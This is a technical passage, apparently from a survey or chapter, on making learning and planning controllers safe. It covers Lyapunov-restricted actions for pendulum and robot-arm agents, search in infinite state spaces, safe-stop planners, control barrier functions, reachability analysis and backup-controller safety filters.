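The guarantee for learning trials in Experiment 2 comes from the second theorem, which requires a minimum probability q that the agent picks a descending action. Perkins and Barto set q to 0.1, the probability of a random action. But the agent chose its random actions uniformly from four, and only two of them always add energy, so q should be 0.05. The pendulum is still certain to reach the goal eventually, since the theorem only requires q to be positive, but the bound on how long this may take is much weaker. If the pendulum needs ten descents in a row, halving q makes the guaranteed probability of such a run 1,024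 times smaller.

These experiments tested reliability more than safety, because the simulated pendulum had nothing to hit. But Perkins and Barto treated an energy limit of 2 as a safety constraint, since too much energy could damage real equipment. The first three agents all stayed within it, including the one with only constant torques, because the motor stopped adding energy at that point. Without such a limit, some agents learned to spin the pendulum ever faster, and the simulation had to cap the pendulum's speed at 6. At that speed its kinetic energy is 18, nine times the energy it needs to reach the top.

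### Why the restricted agent ended up slower

By the end of training, the order had reversed. All four agents beat the pumping controller's 24.8 seconds in test trials, but the restricted agent took 21.0 seconds, while the agent in Experiment 4, the freest, took 18.7. The restriction therefore added about 12 per cent to the time.

Adding energy as fast as possible at every moment is not the fastest way to add energy overall, because the motor adds energy at the rate uθ̇, which is close to zero whenever the pendulum is nearly still. The pendulum has to stop each time it changes direction, so a fast policy gets through these turns quickly.

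The restricted agent has to push in the direction of motion, which delays the turn. Suppose the pendulum is swinging outwards and is 30 degrees from the bottom. Gravity alone would pull it back with an acceleration of 0.5. The restricted agent's full outward push reduces this to 0.275, while an unrestricted agent can push inwards and raise it to 0.725. The inward push removes only a little energy because the pendulum is already slow. It also makes the pendulum turn sooner and spend more of its time at speeds where the motor can add energy quickly. The restricted agent partly made up for this by switching to the half-torque controller near the turns, which gives an acceleration of about 0.39 in this example.

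Calculations of the fastest swing-up support this explanation. In *Time-Optimal Swing-Up and Damping Feedback Controls of a Nonlinear Pendulum*, Chernousko and Reshmin computed it for torque limits of 0.2 and 0.25, one below and one above the limit that Perkins and Barto used. The fastest policy always uses full torque and usually reverses it while the pendulum is still moving. The restriction forbids the motor from pushing against the motion, but the motor must do so either just before or just after such a reversal.

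The agent in Experiment 4 also benefited from not having to coast once the energy reached 2. It could keep accelerating towards the top and brake on arrival. Åström and Furuta found the same pattern in the fastest strategies for their pendulum. When the pivot could accelerate at five times the strength of gravity, the energy overshot its target by more than 200 per cent. They considered such strategies quite sensitive, because the pendulum has to lose the excess energy quickly as it approaches the top. For practical use, they recommended aiming for 10 to 20 per cent too much energy and catching the pendulum near upright. Perkins and Barto did not test whether their faster agents were also more sensitive.

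The unrestricted agents' advantage also depended on switching exploration off. In the last 1,000 learning trials, with exploration still on, the restricted agent averaged 21.2 seconds and the agent in Experiment 4 averaged 22.3. A random action can undo much of an unrestricted agent's progress, whereas in Experiment 1 even a random action adds energy. An agent that has to keep exploring, for instance because its surroundings may change, might therefore perform no worse with the restriction.

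### Keeping a noisy pendulum upright

Experiments 5 and 6 added random disturbances to the pendulum's position, so no controller could hold it upright indefinitely. The agent's objective was to minimize the number of seconds, out of 999 in each trial, that the pendulum spent more than about 30 degrees from upright. The agent chose a new action every 0.3 seconds.

In Experiment 5, the agent had three controllers that behaved identically outside the upright zone, adding energy if the pendulum had less than 2 units and braking if it had more. Inside the zone, one applied full clockwise torque, one applied full anticlockwise torque and one applied zero torque. The agent therefore only had to learn how to balance the pendulum. In Experiment 6, the agent had these same three torques everywhere, so it had to learn the swing-up as well.

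Over the first ten test trials, the average cost was 287 seconds in Experiment 5 and 925 in Experiment 6. The best single controller, which switches the motor off in the upright zone, has a cost of about 570. Over the last 100 test trials, the averages were 193 and 203. Perkins and Barto described this difference as on the edge of statistical significance. The restriction did not visibly worsen performance here. It left the agent free inside the upright zone, where a good policy keeps the pendulum about 80 per cent of the time.

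The agents in Experiments 5 and 6 had the same weak guarantee that the pendulum would keep returning to the upright zone. Yet in Experiment 6, the pendulum spent no time in the zone in many test trials, some after 200 learning trials. In the worst test trial of Experiment 5, it was upright for more than a third of the time. This difference came from the design of the controllers, not from the guarantee.

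### Moving a three-joint arm

The simulated arm had three links and three motors. Its state consisted of three angles and three speeds, compared with one of each for the pendulum. The agent had to move the arm from one of nine starting positions until it was stretched out horizontally and at rest. The cost at each moment was the squared distance of the joint angles from their goal plus the squared torque beyond what was needed to hold the arm there.

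In pilot experiments, Perkins and Barto found it virtually impossible for an agent to reach the goal with constant torques. All the arm agents therefore used controllers based on feedback linearization, a standard technique in robotics. The controller calculates the torques that cancel gravity and the forces between the joints, then adds a correction as if each joint moved independently. This simplifies the mathematics but often wastes effort, because the motors work against movements the arm would make naturally. A learning agent can reduce the waste by choosing when to use each controller.

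The unrestricted agents had five controllers. The first moves the arm to the goal from any starting position and supplies the Lyapunov function. The second does the same faster and with more effort, and the third does it more gently. The last two fold the outer links in and leave the arm 90 degrees from the goal. The restricted agents had the first controller and versions of the other four wrapped to guarantee that the Lyapunov function decreases.

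The robot arm comparison is cleaner than the pendulum comparison because both action sets had five actions and differed only in the wrapping. Perkins and Barto ran it without noise in Experiments 7 and 8, and with random disturbances to the joints in Experiments 9 and 10. Each test suite had one trial from each starting position, and trials timed out after 250 seconds.

| | Experiment 7: restricted | Experiment 8: unrestricted | Experiment 9: restricted, noisy | Experiment 10: unrestricted, noisy |
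|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average test cost, first 10 suites | 445 | 2,219 | 458 | 1,168 |
| Average learning cost, last 100 suites | 353 | 442 | 360 | 474 |
| Average test cost, last 100 suites | 320 | 284 | 327 | 308 |
| Highest cost of a single test trial | 2,412 | 244,510 | 2,488 | 244,580 |
| Longest test trial | 10.9 seconds | Timeout | 12.4 seconds | Timeout |

Using only the first controller gives a cost of 434 without noise. The unrestricted agent could have matched this from the first trial by always choosing that controller, but its early average was five times as high. This average is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus 1,900, because a few disastrous trials dominate it. In the worst trial, the cost was about a hundred times the restricted agent's maximum. Such failures are possible because an agent that keeps choosing one of the folding controllers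 leaves the arm folded until time runs out.

As with the pendulum, the unrestricted agents did better in the end. The restricted agent's final test cost was 13 per cent higher without noise and 6 per cent higher with it. During exploration, however, its cost was 20 per cent lower without noise and 24 per cent lower with it.

Perkins and Barto again gave q, the minimum probability per step that an unrestricted agent chooses a descending action in learning trials, as 0.1. It should be 0.02, because only one of the five controllers is guaranteed to descend from every state, or to have some chance of descending when there is noise.

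### Loosening the restriction after training

In their earlier pendulum experiments, Perkins and colleagues had seen the same reversal with a different learning algorithm, Q-learning. The most restricted agents did best at first, but the least restricted agent did best in the final tests, where it was about 6 per cent faster than the pumping controller. To avoid the restricted agents' loss in final performance, Perkins and colleagues suggested having a proven controller share control with the learner, whose share would gradually rise to 100 per cent.

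In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) describe a program that picks, at each step, either a baseline controller, which reaches the goal with high probability, or the policy that is still learning. The learner acts if its estimated value exceeds the best so far in the trial by a set margin. Otherwise, it acts with a probability that rises from one trial to the next until the baseline is no longer used. In simulated control tasks, the method reached the goal more often throughout training than the other methods tested, and its returns (total rewards) matched or exceeded theirs. Once the baseline is gone, nothing prevents the learned policy from failing. Bolychev and colleagues could prove only a lower bound on its probability of success, under further assumptions.

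Malaniya and colleagues instead kept the proven controller always available in their wrapper for trained policies. They compared wrapped and unwrapped versions of the same policies, using six settings of the wrapper in each of four tasks, two of which were swing-up problems. For the best-trained policies they tested, wrapping significantly raised the return in 11 of the 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in 12. It lowered the return in the remaining one, which used the strictest setting in a task where a robot can collect a moving treasure on its way to the goal. However, they had chosen these policies from the middle of the top third of the range of returns, and wrapping might have lowered the return of a better policy more.

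## Planning by search when the number of states is infinite

The agents in these experiments learned by trial and error. With a model of the system, a program can instead search for a good plan before acting. This works well when the number of states is finite, as in finding a route on a road map. Perkins and Barto pointed out in a 2001 paper that when the number of states is infinite, many standard search algorithms never stop if the problem has no solution, and some may not stop even if it has one. They used Lyapunov analysis to prove that solutions exist and that search algorithms will find them, and illustrated the approach on a simulated robot arm.

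### How a search can run for ever

A* always extends the partial plan n with the lowest score,

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost so far and h(n), the heuristic, is an estimate of the remaining cost. It stops when the plan with the lowest score already reaches the goal. If the heuristic never overestimates the remaining cost, this plan is the cheapest one, because every other plan will cost at least its present score.

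Suppose the first state offers two actions. One leads straight to the goal at a cost of 2. The other leads into an endless chain of steps that cost ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, whose total never reaches 1. Without a heuristic (h = 0 everywhere), A* scores every plan along the chain below 1, so it keeps extending the chain and never picks the plan that costs 2. A heuristic that estimates 2 for each state on the chain would prevent this, because A* would immediately pick the plan that reaches the goal. That estimate is not too high, since the chain never reaches the goal.

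A* can follow the chain forever because the step costs approach zero. If every step costs at least some fixed positive amount and each state has finitely many actions, A* finds a solution whenever one exists, since any endless path eventually costs more than the solution. *Directed Reachability for Infinite-State Systems* (2020) relies on this property for A* on infinite graphs and notes that zero-cost steps would destroy it. Even with a minimum cost per step, A* can run forever on a problem without a solution. For example, if a counter starts at zero, the only action adds 1 and the goal is −1, A* can keep trying larger numbers forever.

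Greedy best-first search, which ranks plans by h alone, can also follow an endless path when every step has the same cost. *Directed Reachability* proves that it finds any reachable goal if each state has finitely many successors and h grows without limit along every endless path that never repeats a state. The value of h on such a path eventually exceeds every value on a path to the goal, so the search abandons the endless path.

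Real-time search is for agents that cannot wait for a complete plan. The agent looks a few steps ahead, makes the most promising move, updates its heuristic and repeats. Proofs that it reaches the goal often depend on a finite number of states. The proof in *Avoiding and Escaping Depressions in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (2014), for instance, starts from the assumption that an agent travels forever. With finitely many states, the agent must eventually revisit one, which leads to a contradiction.

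In an infinite state space, an agent may never revisit a state. Suppose that the states are the whole numbers, the agent starts at 0, the goal is at −3 and each move to a neighbouring number costs 1. The heuristic is correct to the left of 0 but is 0 for every positive number, which is far too low. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 + 2 = 3 for a move to the left with 1 + 0 = 1 for a move to the right. It moves right and raises its estimate for 0 to 1. At 1, moving left scores 1 + 1 = 2 and moving right scores 1 + 0 = 1, so it moves right again, and the same comparison repeats at every later state. A* would solve this problem, because the total cost of a plan to the right grows with every step.

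### What descent changes

Suppose that the allowed actions meet the condition of the first theorem above, with a Lyapunov function L that drops by at least Δ per step, and that every state outside the goal set has at least one allowed action. Then every path reaches the goal within k = ⌈L(s₀)/Δ⌉ steps, so a solution exists and no path can go on forever.

If each state also has at most b allowed actions, and each action has only one possible result, the search tree has at most bᵏ complete paths. With k = 5 and b = 3, the tree has at most 243 complete paths and 364 nodes, including the start, so even an exhaustive search would finish quickly. A* now stops whatever the step costs are, because the tree has no infinite path. Real-time search also reaches the goal within k moves, however misleading its heuristic is. In the example with whole numbers, L could be the distance to the goal. The agent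 would then have to move left each time and would reach the goal in three steps.

A solution exists even under a weaker condition. If at least one action in each state lowers L by Δ, following such actions leads to the goal, even if the agent has other actions available. This helps A* by limiting the cost of the best solution. Suppose that a descending path takes at most five steps and each step costs between 1 and 3. The best solution then costs at most 15, so A* never has to extend a plan beyond 15 steps. If each state has six actions, three of which descend, there are up to 6¹⁵, or about 470 billion, plans of that length, compared with up to 243 complete plans if the designer allows only the descending actions.

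These are worst cases, and a good heuristic can reduce both numbers greatly. A* finds the optimal plan only among those the restriction allows, and a better plan may require L to rise for a while, as the pendulum's fastest swing-up does.

A finite tree can still be too large to search. In the learning experiments, the restricted agent chose among five controllers for a robot arm once a second and, in test trials without noise, took up to 10.9 seconds to reach its goal. Five choices at each of 11 steps give a tree with up to 49 million paths. In a continuous state space, merging paths rarely saves work, because two different paths almost never end in exactly the same state. Real-time search avoids building the whole tree, and with descent-only actions it still guarantees that the agent reaches its goal.

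When actions are continuous, even a search tree of limited depth has infinitely many branches. *Near-Optimal Search in Continuous Domains* describes an algorithm for such problems that aims to find a plan within a chosen accuracy of the best one. The user must supply a heuristic and a limit on plan length. A Lyapunov function can provide this limit, because any descending plan reaches the goal within ⌈L(s₀)/Δ⌉ steps.

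### Lyapunov functions as heuristics

Heuristics and Lyapunov functions both measure how far a state is from the goal. A perfect heuristic would give the true lowest remaining cost, which is itself a Lyapunov function if every step has a positive cost, since it falls along the cheapest path by exactly the cost of each step. *Lyapunov functions in planning*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook *Planning Algorithms* (2006), explains that a Lyapunov function, like the lowest remaining cost, keeps a path from getting trapped in a local minimum. It only has to allow steady progress, not give the optimal cost, so a designer may be able to find one without solving the whole planning problem.

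A Lyapunov function can also bound the remaining cost. Suppose that L is 10 now and 0 at the goal, that each step lowers it by between 2 and 5, and that each step costs between 1 and 3. The system needs between two and five steps to reach the goal, so the remaining cost is between 2 and 15. A* can use the lower bound as a heuristic and still find the lowest-cost plan. A program can use the upper bound to discard any other partial plan that is certain to cost more.

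Ohlin, Rantzer and Tegling (2024), in *Heuristic search for linear positive systems*, credit Perkins and Barto's 2001 paper with highlighting the connection between heuristics and Lyapunov analysis. They applied heuristic search to networks whose state is a list of non-negative quantities, such as the traffic at each node. These quantities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many states. Under certain conditions, however, they could convert the problem into one with a single discrete state for each node, plus a goal state. For example, if 70 per cent of the traffic at a node moves to the next node, 20 per cent stays and 10 per cent leaves the network, these percentages become the probabilities of moving on, staying and reaching the goal.

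The lowest possible cost from a state x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is then

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ,

so the program only has to find n numbers to cover infinitely many states. The search narrows these numbers down from above and below. In ordinary shortest-path problems, an upper limit mainly saves computation. Here it also guarantees that the resulting controller is stable, which is not otherwise certain. The method depends on the linear form of the dynamics and costs, which a swinging pendulum, for example, does not have.

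### Planning on a coarse grid

Dynamic programming computes the lowest remaining cost J(s) from every state, using the equation

J(s) = min over a of [c(s, a) + J(s′)],

where c(s, a) is the cost of action a and s′ is the state that follows. If the states are continuous, a program usually computes J only at the points of a grid. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The robot arm's state has six dimensions, so a grid with 100 points along each would have a trillion points. Five points along each would give only 15,625. In their 2002 paper, Perkins and Barto cited variable grids, which Rémi Munos and Andrew Moore had used to solve problems with four or, to a degree, five dimensions.

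Planning on a coarse grid takes little computation, but the grid can misrepresent how the system moves. The goal may appear unreachable from some grid points, or the program may compute a policy that never reaches it. Perkins and Barto argued that descent-only actions prevent these problems, so that dynamic programming would produce a working solution on a grid of any resolution. They also hoped to use successively finer grids, so that a usable policy would be available whenever the computation had to stop. These were plans for future work, and the paper reports no experiments with them.

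The braking cart shows how the argument can hold even if the grid is badly wrong. Suppose the grid divides the cart's speed into intervals of 0.5 metres per second and treats every speed in an interval as its midpoint. The agent can brake with a force of 1 or 1.2 newtons for 0.2 seconds, which slows the one-kilogram cart by 0.2 or 0.24 metres per second. From the midpoint of 1.25, the cart slows to 1.05 or 1.01, which is still in the interval from 1 to 1.5. The program therefore puts it back at 1.25, and on the grid the cart never slows down. But the grid affects only which of the two forces the agent picks at each step, and the real cart drops below 0.1 metres per second after five or six steps whichever forces it picks.

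The argument holds only if the program returns some policy even when every action appears to have an infinite cost, for instance by stopping after a fixed number of rounds and choosing arbitrarily among equal options. More importantly, each action must lower L from the system's actual state, which may differ from the nearest grid point. Suppose one interval runs from −0.5 to 1 metre per second. At its midpoint, 0.25, a backward force slows the cart, but if the cart is rolling backwards at 0.3, the same force speeds it up. A program that checks the action only at the midpoint could therefore approve a force that raises L.

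Perkins and Barto's actions for the robot arm avoid this problem because each is a controller that calculates the torques from the arm's actual position and speed. Misrepresenting the dynamics in the grid then does not endanger success, as long as the proof of descent uses the correct dynamics. The resulting policy may still have a high total cost. If it takes at most k steps and no step costs more than c, the total is at most kc, which may be far above the optimum.

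### Planning with a simplified robot

Later work on robots used a similar division of labour to avoid obstacles. A planner that has to react within a fraction of a second often treats the robot as a point that can change direction instantly. A real robot has momentum, so it cannot follow such a path exactly. If the point is moving at 1 metre per second and reverses, a robot that can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared needs one second to match the point's new velocity. If the robot and the point were in the same place when the point reversed, they are one metre apart by the end of that second.

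FaSTrack, which Herbert, Chen and colleagues at Berkeley introduced in 2017, computes in advance how large this error can become. It treats tracking as a game between two players. One moves the planner's point and chooses the wind to make the error as large as possible, while the other controls the robot to keep the error small. The solution gives a maximum error and a controller that keeps the error within it. While the robot is operating, the planner enlarges every obstacle by this maximum and looks for a path through the remaining space. The robot can then follow any path the planner finds without hitting an obstacle, provided it starts close enough to the path and the model and wind limits are correct.

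The planner can therefore be any fast search algorithm that respects the point's speed limit, just as Perkins and Barto could use any learning algorithm. The enlarged obstacles restrict the planner's choices. A drone 0.4 metres wide with a maximum tracking error of 0.4 metres on each side needs a gap of 1.2 metres, so the planner rejects a one-metre gap even if the drone would probably get through. Lowering the point's speed limit can reduce the error considerably. In the example of the sudden reversal, halving the point's speed cuts the error from 1 metre to 0.25.

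Computing in advance is also difficult for complex robots, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Herbert and colleagues demonstrated FaSTrack in simulation with a quadrotor whose state had ten dimensions, following a point in three-dimensional space. They made the computation feasible by splitting the quadrotor's dynamics into smaller parts.

### Keeping a safe stop available

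A tracking bound does not help if the planner leads the robot towards an obstacle it has not yet seen. A path may be free of collisions but end with the robot moving too fast to stop, and a real robot keeps moving when its plan ends. LaValle's textbook points out that its definition of the states a robot can reach without collision allows such paths, since a plan can end before a collision that the robot's momentum would make inevitable.

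Many planners therefore accept a new trajectory only if it includes a way to stop within space that the robot's sensors have shown to be free. The robot stores this stopping manoeuvre, a simple form of backup controller, and starts the new trajectory. If the planner finds another such trajectory in time, the robot switches to it. Otherwise, it carries out the stored stop. If the robot starts with a safe stop, it always has one, even if the planner later fails completely.

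Such a rule limits speed. A drone that can decelerate at 10 metres per second squared needs 5 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 20 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. Keeping its whole planned trajectory within known free space makes it slower still. FASTER, a planner that Tordesillas, Lopez and How at MIT presented in 2019, instead computes a fast trajectory that may pass through unknown space and a safe one that branches off early enough to bring the drone to a stop in known space. The drone flies the part they share, and by the time it reaches the branching point, its sensors have usually revealed more of the space ahead.

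Ren, Zhu and colleagues used the same principle in *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs* (2025) to fly SUPER, a small drone they built that detects obstacles with a laser scanner. Its planner reduced the failure rate by a factor of 35.9 compared with earlier methods, while flying faster and taking half the planning time. In outdoor tests, the drone flew at more than 20 metres per second and avoided thin obstacles. The planner still failed sometimes. A stored stop protects the drone only if the scanner detects the obstacles and the drone follows the planned trajectory closely enough.

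The stop also has to be safe for as long as the robot stays there. A drone can usually hover among trees, but a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air. For an aeroplane, the planner can end each trajectory in a circle that it can fly repeatedly without hitting anything. Unlike descent on a Lyapunov function, these rules do not ensure that the vehicle reaches its goal. If the planner never finds a better trajectory, the drone keeps hovering, and the aeroplane keeps circling until its fuel runs low.

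## Safe sets and how the allowed actions are computed

The planners that store a safe stop reject some trajectories that touch nothing, because those trajectories would leave the vehicle no safe way to continue. A restriction on single actions has to look ahead in the same way. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at up to 5 metres per second squared. If v is its speed and b its strongest braking, it needs

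v²/(2b) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres

to stop. At 30 metres from the wall the car has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid the crash. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it reaches the wall two seconds later at 10 metres per second.

A rule that only forbids actions leading directly into the failure set takes effect too late to stop this car before the wall. If the agent picks an acceleration once a second, the car coasts 20 metres between decisions, so the rule allows coasting until the car is less than 20 metres from the wall. By then it has half the distance it needs to stop. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, therefore distinguish states that are not failures from safe states, in which the system can avoid failure for ever.

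### Control-invariant sets and safe actions

A set of states Ω is control-invariant if every state in Ω has at least one action that keeps the system in Ω for every disturbance within the assumed limits. To guarantee safety, a designer needs a control-invariant set that contains no failure states. For the car, the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/(2b) form such a set. Under full braking, the stopping distance shrinks exactly as fast as the distance to the wall, so the car never leaves the set.

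It is usually easy to find a safe set. The states in which a robot stands still without touching anything form one, because the robot can stay there by never moving. But a robot confined to such a small set is useless. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy motorway and took the off-ramp instead.

Designers therefore want the largest possible set. A largest one always exists because the union of control-invariant sets is also control-invariant. From any state in the union, the system can take an action that keeps it in the original set containing that state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the largest set by its usual name, the viability kernel. The car's set above is the largest, since a car any closer to the wall crashes even under full braking.

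Once the designer has chosen Ω, the safe action set in each state s of Ω is

A(s) = {a : every state that may follow a in s lies in Ω}.

If the system starts in Ω, it stays safe whichever actions the agent chooses from these sets, by the same induction as before. At every state in Ω, the safe action set is nonempty because Ω is control-invariant. Every action in the set keeps the system in Ω, which contains no failure states.

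If the car makes one decision per second, for example, it may coast at 60 metres from the wall but may not speed up, because coasting for a second leaves it 40 metres away, with just enough room to stop. At 50 metres, it has to brake at 2.34 metres per second squared or harder.

If Ω is the largest safe set, no looser restriction could give the same guarantee, because any action it rules out may take the system outside Ω, where no policy is guaranteed to avoid failure. If Ω is smaller, the restriction also rules out some harmless actions.

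Perkins and Barto's descent rule fits this scheme because the states with L ≤ c form a control-invariant set. The rule makes L fall at every step, but safety only requires L to stay at or below c. If the agent may let L rise within that limit, it has more actions to choose from but is no longer guaranteed to reach a goal.

The designer can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or let it propose any action and have a safety filter change those outside A(s). A filter that uses the largest safe set is least-restrictive, meaning it intervenes only when the proposed action could make later failure unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues point out that either a human pilot or a program can propose the actions, and that engineers do not have to repeat the safety proof when they update the program.

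### A barrier function for the car

A filter that changes an action only at the edge of the safe set would let the car drive at full speed to the 40-metre mark and then brake as hard as it can. A control barrier function makes it slow down earlier and more smoothly. For the car, a suitable function is its spare distance,

h = d − v²/(2b),

where d is the distance to the wall. The car is in the safe set exactly when h is zero or positive. The rule is that h may fall, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it:

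dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where the designer chooses the positive number α. If h starts at 60 metres and α is 1 per second, h is still at least 60/e ≈ 22 metres after one second and 8 metres after two. It can approach zero but never cross it.

To turn this into a limit on the acceleration a, note that d changes at the rate −v and v²/(2b) at the rate va/b. The rule becomes

−v − va/b ≥ −αh,

and solving for a gives, for a moving car,

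a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

The table shows the highest allowed acceleration at 20 metres per second, in metres per second squared. Negative numbers mean the car has to brake.

| Distance to wall | Spare distance h | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | +2.5 | +10 | +70 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 | 0 | +20 |
| 50 m | 10 m | −3.75 | −2.5 | +7.5 |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 | −5 | −5 |

With α = 1, the rule doesn't restrict most cars at 100 metres, because it allows acceleration of up to 10 metres per second squared, which few can reach. It forbids speeding up at 60 metres and requires full braking at 40. A larger α delays the intervention, and in the limit the filter acts only at the edge of the safe set. The car has an allowed action for any α, because full braking keeps h constant.

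This last property makes h a control barrier function: every state with h ≥ 0 has at least one available action that meets the rule. The simpler choice h = d lacks this property. Its rate of change is −v, which does not depend on the acceleration, so with α = 1 the rule only requires that v not exceed d. A car moving at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from the wall, satisfies this although it is certain to crash. If it is still moving at that speed when it comes within 20 metres, it breaks the rule, and no acceleration can change its speed instantly. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) states more generally that h ≥ 0 alone does not ensure that an action within the machine's limits can meet the barrier condition.

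The rule also assumes that the filter updates its limit continuously. Suppose the car is 100 metres from the wall and accelerates at the permitted 10 metres per second squared for a whole second. It is then 75 metres from the wall, travelling at 30 metres per second, and needs 90 metres to stop. A real filter therefore has to update many times a second or leave a margin for what happens between updates.

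### Four ways to find the set

The car's largest safe set can be written down because the car moves in one dimension and its stopping distance has a known formula. For most machines, nobody can write down this set. Krasowski and colleagues describe two other ways to check an action. The filter can check that the states that may follow lie in a control-invariant set computed beforehand, or it can predict the system's path at run time and check that the path ends in a set already known to be safe. Reachability and barrier functions usually use the first method, while predictive filters and backup controllers use the second.

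| Method | What the designer supplies | What it guarantees | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | A model, limits on actions and disturbances, the failure set | The largest safe set, up to the error of the grid | Computation grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions |
| Control barrier function | A model and a valid function h | The system stays where h ≥ 0 | A valid h with a large safe set is hard to find |
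| Predictive filter | A model and a small safe set in which plans must end | A safe plan always exists if one exists at the start | The filter has to solve an optimisation problem at every step |
| Backup controller | A model, a backup controller and a small safe set | The system stays where the backup can rescue it | A poor backup can rescue the system from few states |

All four guarantees depend on the model.

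### Working backwards from failure

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts with all non-failure states and removes those from which failure is unavoidable. The first round removes the states where every action may lead to failure at the next step. Each later round removes the states where every action may lead to failure or to a state already removed, until there are no more states to remove.

For a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with one decision per second, the first round removes the positions less than 17.5 metres from the wall, because the car covers that distance in a second of full braking. The next three rounds extend this distance to 30, 37.5 and 40 metres. Later rounds remove no more positions at this speed, because the car can stop in four seconds.

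The method usually works with a number for each state instead of a yes or no. Let g(s) be a safety margin that is negative exactly in the failure set, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, counted as negative inside it. The program computes the function V that satisfies

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of min over w of V(s′) },

where w is the disturbance and s′ the state that follows. V(s) is the smallest margin that the system will ever have if the agent makes the best choices and the disturbance is as harmful as it can be. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set. In continuous time, this equation becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, a type of partial differential equation, which gives the method its name.

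The computer solves the equation on a grid, which limits the method to about four to six dimensions in practice. With 100 points along each dimension and eight bytes per point, a four-dimensional grid takes 0.8 gigabytes and a six-dimensional grid takes 8,000 gigabytes. Using 30 points per dimension reduces the six-dimensional grid to about 6 gigabytes but makes the answer less accurate. At ten dimensions, even this coarser grid needs almost five million gigabytes.

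A neural network can approximate V without a grid. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists applications from walking robots to air traffic control and high-speed car racing. However, a network that estimates V above zero in a dangerous state will allow dangerous actions there, so the approximation has no safety guarantee unless someone verifies it separately.

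### Searching for a barrier function

Using a valid barrier function takes little computation. In many machines, the rates of change depend linearly on the action, just as the car's acceleration sets how fast its speed changes. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality in the action, and a standard optimisation routine can find the allowed action closest to the one the agent proposed.

The hard part is finding h. For systems with polynomial equations, a program can search for a polynomial h and prove the condition by writing certain expressions as sums of squares, which cannot be negative. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) notes that this search scales poorly with the number of dimensions and the degree of the polynomials, and that it often yields much smaller sets than reachability when both methods are possible.

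Engineers can also build a barrier function from a simplified model of the robot with fewer dimensions. *Safety-critical control for autonomous systems* (2024) is a tutorial on doing this for flying, legged and wheeled robots. The real robot then has to follow the simplified model closely enough, which is the problem that FaSTrack solves for planners.

### Checking a plan at every step

A predictive filter does not need a formula for the whole safe set. At each step, it searches for actions that could follow the proposed one, keep the system out of the failure set, and bring it within a fixed horizon to a small set already known to be safe, such as standstill. If the search succeeds, the system carries out the proposed action, and the filter keeps the rest of the plan as a backup, as the planners described earlier keep a safe stop.

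The filter can only certify plans that fit within its horizon. If plans can last at most two seconds and must end at standstill, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can never go faster than 10 metres per second, even on an empty road a kilometre long. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024) notes that the filter recovers the largest control-invariant set as the horizon goes to infinity. But a longer horizon also means more actions to choose at every step, and the filter has to finish before the next decision is due. *A Scalable Safety Critical Control Framework for Nonlinear Systems* weighs this computing load against the poor scaling of precomputed sets and proposes a compromise in which the rescue controller is fixed in advance, so the filter only has to simulate it.

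### Backup controllers

Along with the backup controller, the designer supplies a base set, a small set of states in which the system can demonstrably stay forever. A state is recoverable if the backup controller brings the system from that state into the base set within a fixed time T and keeps it out of the failure set on the way.

The recoverable states form a control-invariant set. If the system is in one of them and follows the backup controller for a moment, the rest of the path still avoids failure and ends in the base set, where the system can stay for any time left over. The new state is therefore recoverable too. To check whether a state is recoverable, the filter only has to simulate one path.

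In May 2016, a filter of this kind saved an F-16 fighter over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot, the agent in this case, passed out in a hard turn and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The filter, called Auto GCAS, detected the coming collision and carried out a fixed backup manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and pulling up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

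The agent's freedom depends on the backup. If the car's backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared and has enough time to stop the car, the recoverable states are the largest safe set. If it brakes at only 2.5, the filter has to keep the car at least 80 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, although 40 metres would be enough with the harder braking.

A filter with a good backup can also be too cautious if it checks the wrong condition. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three designs in simulation. Model predictive shielding checks whether the agent can act for one more step and then safely hand over to the backup. Gatekeeper tries many handover times and lets the agent continue if any of them is safe. Backup control barrier functions use the backup only to define the safe set. They apply a barrier condition to the simulated backup trajectory,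 and the system takes the action closest to the agent's proposed one that meets this condition, even if the backup would act differently.

In one test, a robot had to drive down a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The backup controller drove the robot into a pocket in the side wall. With shielding or the barrier filter, the robot retreated to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it waited in the pocket once and then drove on, because the filter could verify that switching to the backup controller later would be safe. The robot's own controller was in use 87.5 per cent of the time with gatekeeper, compared with 55.3 per cent with shielding and 28.8 per cent with the barrier filter.

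Kim and colleagues proved that gatekeeper accepts every state that shielding accepts, provided its list of handover times includes the next step. One of them, Dimitra Panagou, helped develop gatekeeper. The extra freedom in the hallway relied on a longer forecast. The filter considered up to 10 seconds of the robot's own driving followed by 12 seconds of backup, so it had to predict the obstacle's movements up to 22 seconds ahead.

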